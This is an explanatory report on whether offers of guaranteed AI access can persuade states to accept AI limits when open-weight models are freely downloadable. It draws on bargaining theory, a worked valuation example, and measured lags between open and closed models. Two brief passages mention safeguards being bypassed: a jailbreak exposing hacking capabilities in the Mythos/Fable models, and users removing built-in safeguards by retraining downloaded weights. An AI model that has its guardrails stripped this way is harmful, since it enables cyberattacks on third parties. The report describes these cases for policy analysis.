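# What guaranteed AI access is worth to states when capable models are free to download

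## Access bargains and freely downloadable models

An access bargain is an agreement in which a state accepts limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in exchange for guaranteed access to AI or to some of its benefits. Researchers have proposed several since 2023, partly to bring in countries that do not build advanced AI and so have little reason to sign a treaty restricting it. Under these limits, a state might have to license its AI developers, open its data centres to auditors, or stop trading AI products with countries outside the agreement.

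Guaranteed AI access gives states a reason to sign an agreement only if those that refuse go without such access. Anyone can now download AI models that trail the best commercial ones by months, and nobody checks whether the downloader's government has signed. If a health ministry in a non-signing country can run such a model on rented servers, a promise of access to something similar is a weak reason to accept inspections. How weak depends on the country, the quality of the free models and what the agreement offers.

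### Weights, training and hosted access

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Amazon's Ergo model, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). During *training*, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer requests.

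Training a model and using one both need *compute*, the specialised chips and the data centres and power behind them, but in very different amounts. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites an estimate of $78 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Generating a page of text with a trained model costs around a cent. So a country that could never afford to train a leading model may well be able to afford to use one, if it can get the weights or access to a provider that runs them.

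The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so people can copy them, run the model on their own or rented machines, and train it further on their own data. Many writers, including Dennis and colleagues, use "open-source" to mean roughly the same thing. Amazon (2026) presented Ergo's open weights as a way for customers to keep control of their AI. A *closed model* stays on the servers of its developer or a partner. Outsiders send it requests, an arrangement called *hosted access*, and usually pay for each token (a word or fragment of a word) processed. Companies also sell hosted access to open-weight models, which suits users without their own chips.

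The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began selling hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released the weights on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, the model was closed for practical purposes, and Moonshot could have cut off any customer or country. Moonshot can still deny anyone access to its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

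Governments have this power over closed models as well. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required the developer of the closed models Mythos and Fable to get a licence before exporting them to any foreign person anywhere. The US reportedly did this because someone had found a way around the models' safety guardrails, which exposed strong hacking capabilities. Such a requirement comes too late once people around the world have copied a model's weights.

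### Who has proposed an access bargain

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the access bargain in some detail. A group of states would found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum safety standards. The organization would certify states rather than companies, checking that each state's laws match the standards and that the state can enforce them. To give states a reason to seek certification, certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting AI to those states, including chips, models and finished products. Certification could require a state to adopt these trade bans, so a state that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its certificate.

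The model for this is aviation and shipping, where countries can close their airspace or ports to planes and ships from a country that falls short of international standards. Trager and colleagues add direct benefits for members. The organization could monitor AI firms on behalf of states too small to run a regulator, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology.

Free downloads weaken some parts of this scheme more than others. A ban on exporting models to uncertified states loses most of its force once comparable weights are public, but the chip export ban and the import ban do not. The import ban could even apply to a country that relies on a free model, because Trager and colleagues suggest requiring that any AI involved in developing a product come from training in a certified state. Customs officers would probably struggle to verify this, and Trager and colleagues concede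 that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their licensing rules also depend on the most advanced weights staying with their developers, since regulators would require developers to guard against export and unauthorised copying.

Later proposals rely more on access to chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would likewise allow sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to parties. Its notes also raise the option of barring non-parties from renting chips in member states or using AI models hosted there.

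Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Most of their reasons for it are unrelated to treaties, such as growth in poorer countries or a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms. But they also see it as an answer to a collective action problem. All states might gain from common safety standards, but any single state may prefer to stay out, especially if it fears that joining would hold back its own AI industry. Making the benefits conditional on joining gives such states a reason to join. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the military ones.

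They distinguish three kinds of benefit:

- **Resources for developing AI:** compute, data, technical talent, and information about how to train models.
- **Access to AI systems:** applications, hosted access or open-source models, perhaps with subsidies or lower prices for poorer countries.
- **Money:** a share of AI companies' profits, or of the tax revenue from them.

A negotiator can reserve chips and money for signatories, because a chip or a dollar that goes to Kenya cannot also go to Indonesia. Hosted access to a closed model can also be reserved, since the host can refuse service. Open-source models are a good way to spread AI, which is one of the things Dennis and colleagues want, but nobody can offer them as a reward for signing, because states that refuse to sign get them as well.

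Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and then drafted their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Above a set amount of training compute, developers would have to submit to audits, and states would have to pause a model's development if public AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. The treaty would need both the United States and China. They considered joint research, benefit sharing and trade as incentives, and judged the last two the most promising, but neither is among the provisions they list for the treaty. This makes the treaty awkward to propose to a country with no leading AI developer, because its obligations are fairly specific while the reward is still only a suggestion.

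### The warning that benefit sharing may be redundant

Dennis and colleagues list five challenges for benefit sharing. The first is that a programme to spread AI may be redundant if markets alone spread it widely and quickly. They had decent evidence for this in January 2025. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times in total. Prices for hosted access were falling, and chips were doing more computation per dollar. OpenAI's ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine. They wrote that most of the world could already use free models "near the frontier of AI capabilities".

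They also had evidence on the other side. Moderate use of a leading closed model, which they assumed to be a million input tokens and a million output tokens a month, cost about $18, or around 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online as of 2023. They left the question open, noting that prices were dropping fast. In October 2026, the same amount of text cost $12, a third less, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far more capable model.

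This evidence bears on two separate questions. A development agency wants to know whether people will get the benefits of AI without help. In a country where most people are offline, they clearly will not, so benefit sharing there is not redundant. A negotiator needs to know what a state would get by signing that it would not get otherwise. In that same country, a promise of model access might be worth very little, because people lack connections, devices and electricity, which a better model does not supply. Benefit sharing can therefore be badly needed even where guaranteed access to models gives a state little reason to sign. The redundancy argument is strongest against offers of access to systems, and much weaker against offers of chips or money.

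Dennis and colleagues also saw how the warning might lapse. Open models might depend on the AI market staying competitive, and the rising cost of training could squeeze that competition. Nearly two years later developers are still releasing strong open models, and more of them are American. The releases that matter most for the argument are these:

- **Llama 2 (July 2023).** Meta's model came out the month before Trager and colleagues published their certification scheme, and it supplied the download figures that Dennis and colleagues later used.
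- **DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025).** A Chinese company published this reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in the same month that Dennis and colleagues were checking prices for their report.
- **Kimi K3 (2026).** Moonshot's previous flagship.
- **Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026).** Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. A month later it was the highest-scoring open-weight model in the comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, about three months behind the closed models.
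- **Amazon Ergo (1 December 2026).** This is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, and the highest-scoring American one in Raschka's comparison.

Ergo makes bargaining harder for Washington in particular. While the strongest free models were all Chinese, an American negotiator could at least present hosted access to American AI as a different product, from a supplier that some governments would rather deal with. Now those governments can download Ergo, a strong American model, without agreeing to anything. It is weaker than the best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that may not matter much for many public services.

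### What an assessor has to work out

None of this makes an access bargain worthless. A few months' lead could be valuable in some uses, such as defending networks against hackers, and free weights are no help to a government that cannot pay for the machines to run them. Someone advising a government on whether to sign, or on what to offer, would have to answer roughly these questions:

1. How do the gain from access, the outside option (what the state can get without signing) and the cost of the obligations combine into an estimate of what an offer is worth?
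2. How far do free models trail the closed frontier, and is the lag growing or shrinking?
3. How much would a developing economy gain from having the better model during that lag?
4. What chips, power and staff does it take to run a free model at a useful scale?
5. Can a country build a national model on open weights, suited to its own languages and under its own control?
6. How do Chinese open releases, which require no signature, compare with Western offers that come with conditions?
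7. What would a signatory have to give up?
8. Would developers have to stop publishing their strongest weights before the bargain could work?
9. Does the record of earlier technologies support the estimate?
10. What can the states with advanced AI still offer that nobody can download?

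## Calculating what an offer of access is worth

A state gains by signing an access bargain if the AI on offer is worth more than what the state could get without signing, by a margin larger than the cost of its obligations. With everything in dollars a year, the condition is:

*value of the offer − outside option > obligation cost*

The value of the offer is what the promised AI would add to the country's economy and public services, less any price the state pays for it. The outside option is what AI would add if the state refused, whether through free models, commercial subscriptions or a rival's offer. The obligation cost is what the state loses by keeping its side of the agreement.

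Governments do seem to reason roughly like this. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) reviews research on how the European Union (EU) got candidate countries to adopt its rules. In its model, a candidate accepts the rules if it thinks the reward outweighs the burden of meeting them. The model fits the Central and Eastern European candidates well, since they adopted EU rules only selectively until the EU offered them membership. After that, the EU's conditions became the main reason they adopted its rules. But a government also has to keep its voters and coalition partners, and groups with the power to block a deal can force it to reject one that would benefit the country.

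### The outside option in bargaining theory

The subtraction comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which covers how much each of two people should expect to gain from a deal. Nash set the value of not cooperating at zero for both people, so the value of a deal to each is how much better off it leaves them than no deal would.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill receives a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 units to him, and gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him. His gain is 12, and Jack's, calculated the same way, is 5. Under Nash's assumptions, the two choose the deal with the largest product of gains, here 12 × 5 = 60. If they can also pay each other money, their profits are equal.

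Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. These assumptions describe treaty negotiations poorly, but the zero point doesn't depend on them, because a state has no reason to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than refusing.

A better outside option may also get a state better terms, depending on whether the state has to leave the negotiations to use it. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar and one of them has an alternative worth 30 cents. If we treat the 30 cents as that person's zero point, as Nash would, they split the remaining 70 cents equally and that person gets 65 cents in total.

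Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, get a different answer. Their bargainers take turns making offers, and each can walk away for good to take their best alternative. If both are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, they split the dollar about evenly. The 30-cent alternative makes no difference, because nobody would give up 50 cents to take it. A bargainer whose alternative was worth 60 cents would get 60 cents.

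Free models look more like Nash's case, because a government can download one today, use it throughout the negotiations and still sign next year. Better free models should therefore strengthen its bargaining position even if it intends to sign. An exclusive contract with a rival supplier is closer to walking away, and it would affect the terms only if it were worth more to the state than the deal it expected from the talks.

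### Rewards that a club can withhold

Economists call a good *excludable* if its supplier can keep people who haven't paid from using it. Excludability matters a lot in the theory of clubs, which the economist James Buchanan set out in 1965. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, explains that club goods, such as swimming pools, are excludable and non-rival, meaning one member's use leaves the good available to the others. Buchanan, who called his theory one "of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion", argued that people hesitate to share costs if they expect to enjoy the benefits without paying.

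An access bargain is a club whose members accept limits on AI in exchange for access. A closed model suits it well because serving another country doesn't use the model up, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* notes that the provider keeps full control over how people use it. Scholefield and colleagues quote earlier research that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", but compute is also rival, so each new member adds to the giver's costs. Published weights are non-rival, like a closed model, but they are not excludable.

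Buchanan thought that flexible enough property law could make exclusion possible in almost any case, including lighthouses and vaccines. Published model weights are probably an exception. A licence could forbid their use in non-signing countries, but a government there could ignore the licence unless some court had power over that government. Non-signing countries can be excluded from future models only if developers hold those models back, which is the subject of proposals for release restraint.

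He also expected less cooperation in large groups. People in a small group adapt to each other and may keep to a shared rule, while each person in a large group takes everyone else's behaviour as given and declines to contribute. Most of the world's nearly 200 states are like members of a large group, since a signature from a country without an AI industry barely changes the global risk.

### How free models change the terms

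Free models directly improve what a state has if it declines an offer of access. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* lists among their benefits that even smaller governments get advanced capabilities and avoid much of the expense of developing their own models.

Free models also weaken the threat to withhold access. In 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman described how countries could use trade to dominate others. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports on a working paper that tests his predictions by measuring how much power countries get from threatening to disrupt trade. The paper found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. A threat to cut off AI relies on the same kind of dependence, but a country that can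 switch to a free model loses only the difference between the two models, plus the time and money it takes to switch.

The EU's experience supports the same conclusion. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that the EU's threat to withhold a reward is more credible when the candidate country has few alternatives, and when no other power offers something comparable on easier terms. An open-weight model comes on about the easiest terms possible, since states can download it for free.

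Free models could raise or lower the obligation cost. A state gives up less by promising not to train large models if it can adapt a free one and had little reason to train its own. But an agreement might also forbid members to use models from uncertified developers, or to trade in products made with them. As free models spread and local firms build more on them, a state would lose more by accepting such a rule. Data-centre inspections could also become more of a burden once ministries and hospitals run models on their own machines.

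### An illustrative calculation

Consider an imaginary state with a GDP of $150 billion. All the figures here are illustrative, and estimates for real economies need a good deal more work. Suppose that:

- Frontier AI serving all of the state's demand would add $3.0 billion a year, or 2% of GDP.
- A free model serving the same demand would add 85% as much, or $2.55 billion.
- The obligations would cost $0.5 billion a year.
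- The offer is hosted access to a frontier model for all of the state's demand, at no charge.

Whether the state should sign depends mostly on how much of its demand it could serve with the free model.

| Position without signing | Outside option | Gain from access | Gain after obligations | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample chips | $2.55 billion | $0.45 billion | −$0.05 billion | Refuses |
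| Chips for 30% of demand | $0.765 billion | $2.235 billion | $1.735 billion | Signs |
| Chips for 30% of demand, rented hosting for the rest | $2.15 billion | $0.85 billion | $0.35 billion | Signs |

With ample chips, the state can run the free model wherever it would have used the frontier one. Access then adds only $0.45 billion ($3.0 billion − $2.55 billion), which is less than the obligations cost, so the state refuses. It would sign if the free model were worth slightly less, 83% as much as the frontier model instead of 85%.

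With chips for only 30% of its demand, the state gets 30% of $2.55 billion from the free model, or $0.765 billion. Access now adds $2.235 billion and the state signs, although the free model is as good as before. This calculation assumes that every unit of demand is equally valuable. A sensible government would give its scarce chips to the most valuable uses first, so it would get more than $0.765 billion without signing, and the gain from signing would be smaller.

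If the state can also rent hosting for the free model, at $0.4 billion a year for the remaining 70% of its demand, the outside option rises to $2.55 billion − $0.4 billion = $2.15 billion, and the gain from access falls to $0.85 billion. The state still signs, but the rental market has cut the offer's value by more than half. If the frontier provider also charged $0.4 billion, the gain would drop to $0.45 billion and the state would refuse.

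If a state refuses an offer of access, the giver can add money. The state with ample chips would need only $0.05 billion a year more to break even. Suppose its limits on AI are worth $0.25 billion a year to the giver, after the cost of providing access. A deal would then produce a joint gain of $0.2 billion a year. Nash's equal split gives each side $0.1 billion, so the giver pays the state $0.15 billion a year on top of the access. If the limits were worth less than $0.05 billion a year to the giver, no payment could make the deal worthwhile for both.

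### Dividing the gain between chips and the model

The state with enough chips to meet 30% of its demand gains $2.235 billion from hosted access. Part of this gain comes from the better model and part from the extra compute that runs it. The size of each part depends on which we add first.

Suppose the state gets the extra compute first. It goes from serving 30% of its demand with the free model to serving all of it, and the value rises from $0.765 billion to $2.55 billion. That increase of $1.785 billion is 80% of the total gain. Replacing the free model with the frontier model adds the remaining $0.45 billion.

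Now suppose the state gets the better model before the extra compute. On its existing chips, frontier AI is worth 30% of $3.0 billion, or $0.9 billion, so the better model adds only $0.135 billion. The extra compute then raises the value from $0.9 billion to $3.0 billion, an increase of $2.1 billion, or 94% of the total gain.

The two answers differ by $0.315 billion, which is the benefit of using a better model for the 70% of demand that the state couldn't serve before. The state needs both the model and the compute to get this benefit, so it counts toward the value of whichever is added second. Dennis and colleagues argue more generally that sharing a large amount of one AI resource may do little good where the others are missing.

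A negotiator should value the compute and the model in the order that matches the state's prospects of getting compute. If the state will soon have enough compute without the deal, perhaps because it is building data centres, the frontier model is worth $0.45 billion to it. If it has no way to get more compute, the frontier weights alone are worth $0.135 billion, far less than the obligations cost. Compute alone would be worth $1.785 billion, enough for the state to sign without being offered a better model.

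An offer of hosted access includes the provider's compute. Dennis and colleagues note that fees for hosted models typically cover compute and infrastructure. So a country that hosts its best model for a state short of chips is mostly giving away compute. A rival could match most of the offer by hosting a freely downloadable model at no charge. If one did, the state's gain from signing would fall to $0.45 billion, and it would refuse.

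### Credibility and conditionality

So far the state has assumed that it will receive what the giver promises. In practice, each side has to consider whether the other will keep its word, and an offer that reassures one side tends to make the other more worried.

Published weights are a very reliable gift, since their developer can't recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can even get around a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. A state that has downloaded the weights doesn't need to worry that a new government abroad will take them away, but the weights are useless as a conditional offer because the state keeps them even if it expels the inspectors.

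With hosted access, by contrast, the host can cut off any state, including one that has kept the terms. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states might go back on their commitments, and that a country which had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. They expect recipients to be sceptical, given the record of foreign aid. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than that.

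To include this doubt in the calculation, suppose the state bears the cost of its obligations whatever happens and falls back on its outside option if the host breaks the promise. The state with chips for 30% of its demand and no hosting to rent should then sign if it sees more than a 22% chance that the host will deliver ($0.5 billion ÷ $2.235 billion). If it can rent hosting for a free model, it should sign only if it sees more than a 59% chance ($0.5 billion ÷ $0.85 billion). A state with better alternatives therefore needs more confidence in the host before it signs. Both figures are too low if the state would let its own capacity run down while it relied on the host.

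Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found the same tension in the EU's offers of membership. If the EU needs a candidate less than the candidate needs the EU, its threat to withhold membership is credible, but the candidate has more reason to doubt that the EU will let it in. An AI provider that would lose little by cutting a country off is in a similar position.

Their review also covers compliance after countries had joined the EU and so already had its largest reward. They had expected compliance to get worse, but the new members' record on single-market law held up well, with Poland the main exception. The EU could still take members to court and have them fined for breaking this law. It was much less able to punish a member that weakened its democracy, because sanctions required near-unanimity among the other members and the threat of them wasn't credible. So a reward that the giver can't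 take back may be workable if the agreement includes another penalty that the giver can impose.

Some offers fall in between. A giver could hand the weights of a closed model to signatories alone. That would reward signing, but the giver couldn't take the weights back to punish a later breach, and a single leak would make the model free for everyone. Delivered chips also stay with the recipient, but they age, so the giver can make the next delivery depend on good behaviour. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed, which gives the provider more control and the recipient less security.

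### Errors that reverse the answer

A negotiator needs to know what signing adds. An analyst who compares the offer with having no AI at all will greatly overestimate its value. For the state with ample chips, that comparison gives a gain of $2.5 billion a year after obligations, but signing would leave the state $0.05 billion a year worse off. The mistake is easy to make because most estimates of AI's economic value measure what AI adds in total.

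The opposite error is to assume that a state already has a model's benefits if it can download the model. That assumption puts the gain from access at $0.45 billion even for the state with few chips and nowhere to rent more, whose real gain is about five times that.

Test scores can also mislead, because the 85% in the example is a share of economic value, which benchmarks don't measure. A free model might match the best closed one at a translation office's work but be far less useful to a team defending a power grid.

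If the agreement would stop a state from using free models, an analyst might also count their value twice, first as the outside option and again as an obligation cost. The obligation cost should include only what the state would miss while it had frontier access, such as the ability to keep sensitive records on its own machines.

A state that imports its AI should compare the model on offer with the best one it can download, wherever either comes from. The gap between American and Chinese models matters for a deal between those two countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead, and argues that states' incentives to enter an agreement may depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next one.

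Finally, an agreement may last for years, and the free models will improve in the meantime. A guarantee of access to one particular frontier model would lose its value as soon as an equally good model was free to download, while one that covers whatever is at the frontier each year holds its value better, provided that free models don't catch up.

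## Measuring how far free models trail the frontier

Recent estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from two to ten months. Most of the disagreement comes from different tests and different definitions of catching up. Anyone estimating what an offer of access is worth needs to know which tests and which definition a figure is based on, since a two-month lag and a ten-month lag would lead to very different valuations.

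### Months and points

Two measures describe how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag is the time, in months, since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. On a chart of capability over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

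Both need a scale that works for several years of models. A single benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, doesn't provide one because developers improve their models until all the leading ones score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a statistical model that estimates together how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. A simple average would be unfair because models have taken different sets of tests, and some tests are much harder than others. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model from the American developer Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

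In May 2026, Epoch put the average lag since January at four months and the average score gap at 8 points. For each day of the period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

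The measured lag depends on which rule is used, as a few of Epoch's scores show. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind when it came out. But the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily, so under the generous rule they probably count as level, which gives a shorter lag.

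The score gap doesn't depend on any such rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored nearly 8 points more. Epoch compares an 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So the four-month lag and the 8-point gap measure different things, and converting one into the other will give a wrong result.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had used a slightly different calculation and estimated an average lag of about three months since January 2023. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later figure of four months is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The lag has also varied widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V2, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

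The most recent general estimate is Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. He used another composite scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. He counted back to Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to score at least 337. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model was released in that time. The lag is lowest on release day, but a government that relies on free models also has to wait for the next one. Epoch's daily average includes that wait.

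### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an April 2026 open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

It combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The AI models are treated like students and the benchmark tasks like exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

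*p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))*

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the capabilities so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high.

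How much the gap matters depends on how hard the task is. Under CAISI's model, if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it more than 99% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. A ministry with mostly easy tasks would hardly notice the difference, but one with hard tasks would find the free model nearly useless for those.

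In its next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found a shorter lag. It evaluated a June 2026 open-weight model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The change from eight months to six does not establish a trend, because the benchmarks changed too. The GLM-5.2 assessment did not test abstract reasoning, one of the areas where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

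The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on cyber tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on these tasks. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, where one task was a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

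Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It had beaten the best American models at front-end coding in tests by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models in cyber capabilities. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of them. The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is quite uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

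Later cyber results are similar to AISI's in July. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, though free models had become much more capable in absolute terms.

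### Why one model gets several lags

Evaluators disagree about how far behind the frontier even a single model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model first matched each open-weight one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks. The table compares those results with the government tests and the developers' own claims.

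| Evaluator and test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all areas | about 8 months | about 6 months |

One likely reason for the spread is that developers can train on public benchmarks. Test questions sometimes end up in the training data, but developers probably more often build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Either way, the score rises faster than the model's usefulness. The newsletter Import AI (2026) raised this suspicion about Kimi K3, which scored extremely well but was brittle in use. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimate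 may be too low.

Ihle (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Training on the public benchmarks may not explain all of this difference, because the private ones also cover different skills. In addition, evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

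The measured gap also depends on the subject tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a few percentage points of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An index with more mathematics would show a much smaller gap. For visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

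All of these figures also leave out some of the strongest closed models. Epoch can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Anthropic, for instance, at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete software exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Unreleased models matter to an access bargain only if the offer includes them.

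Finally, most comparisons ignore price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model many more times on each task, so the effective lag may be shorter than the measured one, at least where the state can check the answers cheaply.

### Can we trust CAISI's eight months?

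CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is the longest of the official ones, and there are decent grounds for doubting it. CAISI is an American agency judging America's main competitor, partly with a test that outsiders can't inspect. It weights five areas equally, but abstract reasoning and cyber had only one benchmark each, so two tests made up two-fifths of the weight in the model's score. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest. A single capability number also misrepresents uneven models, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking appears mediocre at both.

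On the other hand, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. It ran the published weights on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5–10%. It also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency trying to make DeepSeek look bad would be unlikely to report.

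Ihle found a similar lag using private benchmarks and a different method, which is the best support for this estimate. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both include an abstract reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, also reports that free models are very far behind on that test. A lag of eight months seems about right for difficult and unfamiliar work in spring 2026, but too long for routine work.

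### How followers keep up

Closed developers spend far more on compute, so it is a little surprising that free models stay this close. They do so partly because ideas spread. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, the major developers were already publishing research on letting models reason for longer, so competitors knew roughly which approach to try.

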